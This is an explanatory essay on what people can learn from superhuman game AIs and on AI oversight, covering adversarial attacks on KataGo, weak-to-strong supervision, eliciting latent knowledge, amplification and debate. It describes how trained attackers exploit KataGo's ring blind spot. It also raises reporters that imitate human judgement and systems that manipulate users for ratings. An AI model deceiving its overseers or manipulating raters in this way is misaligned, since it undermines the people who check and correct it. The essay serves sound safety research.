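| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king. In one line that followed, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn's advance. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". Provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old idea, and Schut and colleagues think the new element may be the slow, strategic queen sacrifice it makes possible.

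All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The third grandmaster got only two more puzzles right than before, and the fourth only one more. No comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines, so the second set may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the kind of answer that counted.

"Correct" also meant the move that AlphaZero chose. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played another, which counted as a mistake. One grandmaster, who failed to learn a concept that involved giving up material for space, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first set but rejected it in one from the second. If AlphaZero had misjudged a position, a player who learned to share its misjudgement would have scored higher. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that very strong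 players can learn to anticipate some of AlphaZero's choices from a few examples, but it could not have revealed any of AlphaZero's errors.

Nobody could put the ideas into words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from lines of moves. Language models can comment fluently on a game, but this doesn't solve the problem yet. The model in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which comments on Go positions, sometimes misused Go terms, and the researchers found it hard to judge whether its comments were right.

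### Did Go players understand more, or memorise more?

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from programs and have left a far larger record. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They graded each move with KataGo, a strong open-source program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The grade is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which the move lowers the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the grade is 97.

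The grades changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in their records. After 2016, this move tended to come sooner than the earlier trend would predict.

These new moves also improved. Before the superhuman programs, a game's first new move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so small gains per move can add up.

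Players could have achieved this by memorising what the programs play, without understanding it. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% also improved.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99% of games had already departed from every earlier game by move 21.
- Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, which would take a player out of a memorised sequence.
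- The rise in novelty remained after the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. Copying a sequence from those games would no longer count as new.

This is strong evidence that players did not simply memorise whole openings. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because a player could memorise a corner sequence from a program and use it in a new whole-board position, or learn a rule of thumb without knowing why it works. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also be its second choice.

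Other research suggests that professionals have learned something more general. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on one another, by changing the position slightly and recording how KataGo's forecast of who will own each point shifts. Since the programs arrived, professionals have sustained positions whose parts depend more on one another, closer to those in the programs' own games. Such positions would be difficult to sustain by recalling separate corner sequences.

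However, both studies use KataGo as the judge, and professionals train with KataGo and similar programs, so adopting one of its mistakes would have raised their grades. Professionals also do not learn independently of one another. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that chess players who had received more AI feedback used a less diverse set of openings, and 60% of the chess experts surveyed in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style. This is compatible with the rise in novelty in Go, since a move can be new to the historical record and soon become standard. But if most experts learn from the same few programs, they will be less likely to notice an error that those programs share.

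### The positions that KataGo misjudges

KataGo had a serious weakness that, as far as is known, nobody had exploited in about three years of use by professionals and enthusiasts. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found it by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not see the network's weights.

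The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer play. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. They then trained another attacker against the version with this rule.

The new attacker exploits a mistake KataGo makes about which stones are safe. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's own, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere instead of defending it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the attacker captures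 the ring.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. With 10 million simulations, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. More search helped, but it relies on the same network that misjudges the ring.

Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals, so no single scale of strength can describe all three results.

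People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same method to beat several more leading programs.

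### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and later versions almost always beat the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others worked against new attackers.

For the first defence, Wu started a small share of self-play games from hand-made ring positions. The second was an arms race, in which Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. For the third, they trained a program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that KataGo might therefore judge a group's safety by a local method that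 fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move for the defender | Games the defender lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | "gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
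| Arms race | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race | separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race | separately trained ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It plays as if it could then capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids this.

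All the defences made attacks take more computing, and the arms race, combined with a lot of search, nearly stopped one of the new attackers, as the 4% figure shows. In the arms race, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them once they were known. But protection against one ring did not carry over well to others that differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person would find all the rings about equally easy to handle.

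The transformer's losses show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Later networks may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two types against the ring attacker, and Tseng and colleagues mention that a similar hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

Researchers consider self-play the most likely remaining cause of KataGo's mistake with rings. In self-play, a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, and the mistake won't lose either side the game. This problem differs from an unreliable reward because the final scores in KataGo's training were always correct. The games contained too few positions in which the mistake affected the score.

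### What a winning record can tell an overseer

AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. If it had had a 5% chance of losing each game, it would have won all 60 only about 5% of the time, since $0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$. The record is therefore good evidence that it would lose fewer than about one game in 20 against similar opponents playing in a similar way. It provides no such limit for an opponent that looks for positions the program misjudges.

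Let $e(s)$ be the chance that a program makes a losing mistake in position $s$, and let $D$ be the mix of positions that come up in ordinary play. A winning record is evidence about the average, $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}[e(s)]$, and training on results lowers it. An attacker looks for the maximum, $\max_s e(s)$, which can be close to 1 even when the average is tiny, if the bad positions are rare in $D$. An overseer deciding whether to trust a particular judgement in an unfamiliar position needs to know $e(s)$ for that position. The winning record doesn't provide this, and neither does the program's own confidence, since KataGo was over 99% confident of winning in games it was about to lose.

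The attacks also show that a critic need not be as strong as the system it criticises. Wang and colleagues exposed KataGo's errors with a program that amateurs can beat, although Irving and colleagues may be right that only a player of similar strength can judge most of AlphaZero's moves. Once the attacker had found the weakness, it was easy to check, because the record of a lost game is proof of the fault. Tseng and colleagues also point out that people can readily teach beginners to defend against the attack.

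Finding the fault was much harder. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker needed the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. It also needed unlimited practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it relied on the rules of Go to determine whether each attack had worked. Critics of an economic forecast or a medical plan could not replay the case thousands of times.

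## Can a weak supervisor draw out knowledge that never came from human data?

Wang and colleagues needed a huge number of practice games to find KataGo's weaknesses. Weak-to-strong supervision would take less computation to draw out what a strong system has learned, because the developer trains the system to output it. Whether this could work on a program like AlphaZero depends on what the trained network represents and whether a weak supervisor's labels can pick out the right part of that representation.

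### How to measure what a weak supervisor draws out

Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to test, so they used small and large language models from the GPT-4 family as stand-ins for people and their future AI systems. For each task they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They *fine-tuned* a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. This model is the student.
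3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. A stronger network trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same network trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The performance gap recovered is $(64.2-56.6)/(74.9-56.6)=7.6/18.3$, or about 42%.

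The main experiments covered three families of tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on ethics, common sense and other topics | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | from near zero to over 40% | passing labels through models of intermediate size |
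| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | first training the student to predict the text of the replies |

The results were worst on the third task, which is closest to how developers train assistants today. Burns and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless someone improves the method.

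Their most successful improvement changed the training loss for the yes-or-no questions:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f).$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits its target. The combined loss has the same effect as training towards a weighted average of $f_w$ and $\hat f$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.9. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.4. With $\alpha=0.75$, the target is $0.25\times0.4+0.75\times1=0.85$, so training barely changes the student's prediction.

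With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, it protects the student's confident judgements even when the student is wrong. KataGo, for example, would keep its confident misjudgement of the ring positions.

### The chess puzzles

Chess puzzles are the task in these experiments that most resembles AlphaZero's. The model read the moves leading up to a position in a Lichess puzzle as text and had to give the first move of the solution. Burns and colleagues trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 for the student, and tested the student on 5,000 more.

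With the smallest supervisors, students recovered almost none of the gap. They recovered more than 40% only when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the trend on the yes-or-no questions. Some students solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved before any fine-tuning, because training on bad labels made them worse at using a skill they already had.

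Burns and colleagues recovered more of the gap on the puzzles, especially for the largest students, by training in smaller steps. The weak supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which labelled puzzles for a larger one, and that second intermediate model trained the final student. This *bootstrapping* made little difference on the yes-or-no questions and none in predicting which replies people prefer.

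The puzzle results are still weak evidence about self-play, because the language models had learned chess from people. Their pretraining data included games by players with Elo ratings of 1,800 or higher. Solving a puzzle requires finding the best move, which those players may not have found, but their games contained many good moves. This is an example of what Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage", a caveat they apply to their results in general.

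The AlexNet experiment was an attempt to remove this problem. The students were vision networks that had learned from unlabelled images. One recovered 42% of the gap, and a smaller one recovered 58%. This is fairly good evidence that a weak supervisor can draw out a skill that nobody demonstrated during pretraining. But the photographs were still human records, and the categories were kinds of objects that mostly look different from one another. A network that had learned to group similar pictures would already have most of what it needed to classify them. The concepts a supervisor wants from a chess or Go network may correspond less closely to what the network has learned.

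### A student can beat its supervisor without knowing more

Another experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that a recovered gap may have an explanation other than knowledge the student already had. They took correct labels and flipped some at random, so that the labels were exactly as accurate as a weak model's. Students trained on them became much more accurate than the labels.

Suppose that 30% of the labels for some type of question are wrong at random. The best prediction of the next label is still the correct answer, because it matches 70% of the time and the errors have no pattern to learn. With enough examples, a student can average out the mistakes even if it knew nothing about the subject beforehand.

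Systematic errors do not average out, and the student gained little when it could easily work out what its supervisor would say. In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to the text of every question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

Human supervisors make systematic errors, and a language model trained on what people write is likely to be good at predicting those errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that copying the supervisor may be a bigger problem in future than it was in their experiments. Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors in those experiments, but they had not been pretrained to imitate small models like the ones supervising them. A network trained only by self-play might be less prone to copying human errors,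 since it has never had to predict what a person would think.

### What must the student know beforehand?

Theorists have tried to identify when weak supervision works. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats a strong language model as a mixture of many ways of responding, called latent concepts. In this framework, the weak supervisor uses the right concept but carries it out badly.

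In one example, a developer wants GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate while still giving correct answers, and the supervisor is a weaker model, Falcon 7B. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. Fine-tuning on answers like this gave GPT-3.5 the style but made it less useful. When a user asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", its reply offered help but included no rhymes, although the original GPT-3.5 had listed several.

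Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, tuning the strength of training cannot solve this problem. Let $\epsilon_w$ be the supervisor's systematic error, and $\epsilon_s$ the strong model's error before training, which in the example comes from not talking like a pirate. A setting $\eta$ controls how closely training holds the student to its original behaviour. The student's expected squared error is then at least

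$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_w^2+\left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_s^2.$$

No value of $\eta$ removes both the supervisor's error and the student's own. At $\eta=0$ the student takes on all of the supervisor's error, and at very large values it keeps all of its own. At $\eta=1$, a quarter of each squared error remains.

Somerstep and colleagues use the labels only to identify the concept. The developer puts a few of the supervisor's answers into the strong model's prompt, has the strong model answer the other questions again, and trains on the new answers. With pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered in the right style and correctly named Paul Newman. Somerstep and colleagues also used the method to improve mathematical reasoning and to teach an explanation technique.

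The proof that this can work assumes that the desired behaviour is already a mixture of behaviours the strong model has, which is the elicitation assumption in mathematical form. Somerstep and colleagues argue that the problem has no solution without some such link between the model and the task. Their method also relies on a language model's ability to learn a concept from examples in its prompt, and AlphaZero has no prompt. The mixture assumption would still apply to AlphaZero, but a developer would need some other way to meet it.

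### Does the knowledge have to come from pretraining?

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine what happens when a student starts with no knowledge. As in the simplified case that Awano and Suzuki studied, the correct answer depends on one hidden direction $v_*$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. The student has a direction $w$, which training is meant to bring close to $v_*$.

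A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to $v_*$, with an overlap that is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that a student that starts from a random direction makes essentially no progress on certain hard tasks, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to $d$. A useful weak supervisor has an overlap with $v_*$ that does not shrink as $d$ grows, so it remains better than the untrained student.

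They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which data vary most. If this direction is close enough to $v_*$, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the truth more strongly than the supervisor's errors pull it away. After $T$ steps in a very large space, its expected squared distance from the truth is at most about

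$$r^{T}D_0+(1-r^{T})D_\infty,$$

where $r$ is slightly below 1. $D_0$ is the largest squared distance from which the student could have started, and $D_\infty$ is the level at which progress stalls. As training continues, the limit falls from $D_0$ to $D_\infty$. Part of $D_\infty$ grows with the square of the supervisor's bias, so a worse supervisor leaves a less accurate student.

The guarantee holds only if the supervisor's bias is small and the student starts very close to the truth. In Yao and colleagues' three worked examples, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6° to 6.1° from the right direction, although in simulations students succeeded from up to about 50° away. The theorem also puts an upper limit on the student's distance from the truth but does not guarantee that the supervisor is further away than that limit, so the student may not beat its supervisor.

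The proof does not depend on where the training data came from. "Pretraining" in this model is any process that leaves the student close to the right direction. AlphaZero's self-play could do that as well as human text, provided the direction the supervisor wants also matters for winning.

Yao and colleagues also tested real language models at many stages of pretraining, using 154 published intermediate versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. These students learned to judge how helpful or harmless a reply was from labels produced by much smaller models. Weak supervision essentially failed for the earliest versions, such as the first 15 of Pythia. Results improved with further pretraining and eventually levelled off.

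Yao and colleagues describe early failure followed by progressive improvement, although they call this a phase transition, which suggests a sudden change. Their students also did better when a simple probe could read the right answer from the pretrained network's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results. Some of this correlation is expected, since each student was itself a simple readout added to a frozen network. Still, it fits the elicitation assumption, because supervision worked best on networks that already represented the answer in an accessible form.

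Yao and colleagues also list several proofs that a student can beat its teacher without any pretraining, starting from random weights. In some, the student is larger and can represent patterns that the teacher can't. In others, stopping training early prevents the student from learning the teacher's errors. They see no contradiction with their own claim, which is about large language models, because the proofs concern particular simplified settings.

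These results make the elicitation assumption less essential than it first appears. A student can learn an answer it didn't already know if the labels contain enough information about it. But the labels help little when the supervisor does no better than guessing, as most people would on the hardest Go positions, and the student then has to rely on its own knowledge.

### Does AlphaZero's knowledge escape the method?

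By the end of training, much of AlphaZero's skill is in its network, even though that skill did not come from human games. AlphaGo Zero's network was a strong player even without search, and the Generals.io agent needs no search. Knowledge that was not latent in human data can therefore still be latent in the model, which is all the elicitation assumption requires.

A supervisor who trained only the network would still miss whatever the search adds. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the student the search results, such as how often the program tried each move, or by training the network longer to predict those results.

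A more serious difficulty is that the network may have no concept that matches the question. AlphaZero's value output estimates whether White is winning, because training forced the network to predict the winner. But training never required it to represent whether a position would be hard for a human to defend, or whether a plan is risky. The network may represent such concepts anyway if they help it win. McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, though not all the ones they looked for.

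*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the ARC report with the tampered-camera example, explains why labels alone may not solve this. It considers training a *reporter*, an extra component that reads a model's internal state and answers questions in human terms. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, translates what the model believes into human concepts. Another, the *human simulator*, predicts what a person would conclude from the available evidence and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers wherever the person judges correctly, but if the person makes mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits the labels better.

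Suppose a chess novice labels positions by adding up the value of each side's pieces and calling the side with more material the winner. The labels are often right, but they are wrong when a player has given up material for a winning attack. A student trained on these labels could learn either to report who is really winning or to count material. Counting material fits every label, including the wrong ones, so ordinary training favours it. The student would then misjudge the slow queen sacrifice that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero's analysis, even if the network itself evaluated it correctly.

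"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" raises the concern that the human simulator may also be easier to learn. If a model's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could require a lot of computation, while imitating a person takes the same amount however strange the model becomes. The comparison is less clear for a self-play network, because it has no ready-made model of human beliefs, which makes imitation harder than it would be for a language model. But the network doesn't need one to copy a mistake as simple as judging a position by counting material.

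Another approach is to do without the supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of mutually consistent labels, meaning that a language model can predict each label from the others, and then fine-tune the model on them. On tests of truthfulness and of whether mathematical solutions are correct, this worked about as well as training on the right answers. It did no better than chance when the concept was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The model understood the word "sun", but the search had no information indicating that the poems should be sorted that way.

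The poems suggest that for this method to work, the model must have the relevant knowledge and the concept must also be *salient*, meaning that it stands out among the many ways the model could sort its inputs. Truth may be salient in a model trained on human text, but in a network trained to win at Go, the salient distinction is presumably between winning and losing. A supervisor who wants something else would have to supply labels that point to it.

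Even perfect elicitation would only give the supervisor the model's own assessment. For the ring positions, that would be KataGo's mistaken assessment that its stones are safe.

### Can careful supervision of easy cases cover the hard ones?

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments, proposed using both families of methods in his post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. People would carefully supervise the tasks they can check, with AI help where needed. The developer would train the model on the resulting labels and rely on generalisation for the tasks people can't check. If the labels are good enough, the model has few human errors to copy, which removes much of the problem with the chess novice.

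The weak point is the move from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Developers can't use careful labels to distinguish a model that answers truthfully from one that gives the answers a careful checker would accept, because the two models give the same answers on every training task. Developers can estimate how well the method works by training on easy tasks and testing on harder ones whose answers they know, but they have to assume that the pattern continues on tasks whose answers they don't know.

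Burns and colleagues ran a version of this test with chess puzzles. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only, with cutoffs between 800 and 1,300 on the Lichess difficulty scale, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher. The training helped well beyond the cutoff, often up to puzzles rated 1,500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, the fine-tuned models did about as well as before or slightly worse.

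This result raises doubts about the method but doesn't refute it. The ratings measure how hard people find a whole puzzle, while the models had to find only its first move. The models may also have had little further skill on the hardest puzzles to draw out. On the yes-or-no questions, large models that learned only from easy examples often performed well, although adding harder examples generally improved accuracy. How far careful supervision carries over to harder problems therefore seems to depend on the task, which is a difficulty for a method meant for tasks where nobody can measure the result.

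### A weak-to-strong test for a self-play program

None of the studies by Burns, Somerstep, Yao and their colleagues used a student whose skill came from self-play, and even the vision networks learned from photographs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in one respect, because the small model that guides the students had improved through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The students themselves, however, were ordinary pretrained language models. Schut and colleagues trained one version of AlphaZero on another's choices, but the teacher was the stronger of the two.

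A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could freeze AlphaZero's network and have amateur players judge who is winning in a large set of chess endings. They would train a small readout from the network on these judgements, and a second on the correct results to get the ceiling. Tablebases supply those results with certainty for endings with seven pieces or fewer, so the researchers could calculate the performance gap recovered even for positions that no grandmaster understands. This is impossible for most tasks beyond human ability.

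The test could then move from winning to questions that self-play never rewarded the network for answering. If the gap recovered stayed high for winning but dropped sharply for the other questions, and a readout trained on correct answers also did poorly on them, the likely cause would be a mismatch between human and machine concepts. A version for Go could include KataGo's ring positions, which a human amateur can label correctly. For these, the network would have to learn from its supervisor something it had not learned from millions of games against itself.

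## Is AlphaGo Zero a counterexample to step-by-step oversight or a model for it?

Decomposed oversight, unlike weak-to-strong supervision, needs steps that a person can judge, and AlphaGo Zero does not seem to provide such steps for its moves. But some of the researchers who developed decomposed oversight have treated AlphaGo Zero as a model for it since 2017.

### The same loop without tree search

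The comparison comes from *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017), which describes AlphaGo Zero's training loop as two alternating steps. The tree search is *amplification*, which means using extra computation or helpers to get better answers from a model. Training the network to predict the search's choice is *distillation*, which means teaching the model to give those better answers directly.

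Christiano proposes keeping this loop but replacing the search. A model that answers questions could split them into parts, as in iterated amplification, or a model that updates working notes could run many times to "think longer" about an issue.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Model | network that suggests moves and predicts the winner | model that answers questions |
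| Amplification | tree search | a person splits the question and copies of the model answer the parts |
| Distillation | the network learns to predict the search's choice | the model learns to give the combined answer |
| Outside source of truth | the rules, which decide who has won | the person's judgement |

The loop needs a step that makes a model more capable while keeping it *aligned*, meaning that it still tries to do what people want. Repeating this step could produce a model that is both very capable and aligned. This is attractive because nobody knows how to write a reward function covering everything people care about, and the loop does not need one.

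Christiano himself says that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A search finds whatever raises the score, including things its designers never wanted. For example, Christiano and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano is more hopeful about letting a model think longer, but only if it starts out close enough to being aligned.

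He describes AlphaGo Zero's amplification as tree search plus a rollout to see who wins, but its search used no rollouts. This error does not affect the comparison, though the comparison does depend on games finishing.

### What a final score adds

A commenter on the post pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. The result gives AlphaGo Zero a signal that a model answering open-ended questions doesn't have. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

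A developer could take a Go network that plays a little better when it runs for longer and train it to choose quickly the moves it would choose after a longer run. The developer could repeat this many times without ever scoring a game. The network would stop improving once running longer no longer changed its moves, and it would keep any mistake that longer runs didn't correct. Amplification has the same limit, since it can only reach answers that people and their assistants would eventually arrive at by their own standards.

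Another commenter asked whether amplification is grounded too, since it splits questions until they are simple enough for the person to answer without help. The answers to those questions provide reliable facts, but amplification has nothing like a final score for the answer to the original question.

Critics of amplification also doubt that combining good steps produces a good result. If thousands of helpers each handle a small piece of a problem, they may together carry out a plan that none of them understands well enough to object to, even though each piece could pass inspection. In Go, the final score would still reveal a bad plan.

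Go can also make alignment and capability look like the same thing, because people judge a Go program only by whether it wins. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) distinguishes the two. A program that tries to win but plays badly is aligned but not very capable. If a program instead uses tree search to reach positions that an arbitrary value network rates highly, it is capable but misaligned, because it is very good at something other than winning.

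AlphaGo Zero can behave like the misaligned program whenever its network overrates a bad position, because the search then favors moves that lead there. But searching further ahead from that position exposes the error, and training corrects the network. AlexMennen concludes that search improves both capability and alignment, while distillation loses some of each because it only approximates the search. The program improves as long as the gains exceed the losses. Distillation in amplification therefore need not be perfect, provided the next round of amplification recovers what was lost.

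Search failed to correct KataGo's errors about ring-shaped groups of stones because the search and the self-play games shared the network's blind spot. If a person replaced the search, an error that the person and the model shared could survive in the same way.

### Amplification on five small problems

Christiano and colleagues ran their 2018 experiments to find out whether the loop could work without an outside score. They trained small networks to answer questions about:

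- where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items;
- the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables;
- the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern;
- the distance between two points in a network of one-way links;
- the label of the group that a point belongs to, when only one point in each group carries the label.

The shuffle shows how the method works. If $\sigma(x)$ is the place to which one shuffle moves item $x$, then the result of 13 shuffles is

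$$\sigma^{13}(x)=\sigma\big(\sigma^{6}(\sigma^{6}(x))\big).$$

A short program, rather than a person, split the question. It queried the model for where $x$ is after six shuffles, queried it again for where an item in that place would be after six more, and looked up the last shuffle. The researchers also trained another network to imitate this program so that they could call the program less often.

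At first the model answered at random. The splitter could still work out two or three shuffles by looking up single ones, and the model learned those answers. The splitter could then work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. Errors can build up because each answer depends on several others. If every subanswer were right 99% of the time, an answer that needed three of them would be right only about 97% of the time.

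In practice the model still learned all five tasks. It needed at worst modestly more training steps than a network trained on correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. For each task it needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program, compared with tens of millions of correct examples for ordinary training. Learning how to split a problem therefore required much less expert help than learning the answers from an expert.

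These results are good evidence that the loop can stay stable when nobody scores the final answers. However, the model had other support that real problems rarely provide. The simplest questions always received correct answers, the rules for combining answers were exact, and the program that split up the questions made no mistakes.

The same paper gives an example closer to a real problem, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person could ask copies of the model about usefulness, cost and risks, then split usefulness into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers. To combine the answers, the person has to decide, for example, how to weigh a shorter journey for one group against the disadvantages to another. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn these values from how the person combines the answers, but experiments on shuffles can't show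 whether it would.

### Debate follows a single line

In debate, an opponent chooses which part of an answer to examine. Irving and colleagues explain this with Go. A novice who cannot judge AlphaZero's move can ask another copy of AlphaZero for its best reply, then ask the first copy to answer that reply, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score.

With about 250 legal moves at each turn and 150 moves in a game, the full tree has about

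$$250^{150}\approx 5\times10^{359}$$

lines of play. The debate follows one of them, so the novice has to check that 150 moves are legal and count the score once.

A single line of play can represent the whole game tree only if both sides play well. A move wins only if the player has an answer to every reply, and in a debate the opponent chooses the replies. A perfect opponent would play a refutation if one existed, so if that opponent loses, none existed. This would make the 262-move chess ending practical to check, because anyone can watch White give checkmate against perfect defence without reading the table.

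Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. The judge alone can decide problems in P, the class that such algorithms solve. If one debater supplies evidence, the judge can decide problems in NP. Each further statement, with the debaters taking turns, takes the judge one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, including perfect play in generalised Go with a limit on the number of turns.

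Counting prime numbers is a small example. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are seven.

1. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range. She says four up to 8, which is correct, and three from 9 to 16.
2. The other debater, Bob, challenges the second half. Alice says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob challenges 13 to 16. Alice says one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16.
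4. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice has to call one of the two numbers prime, and says 15.

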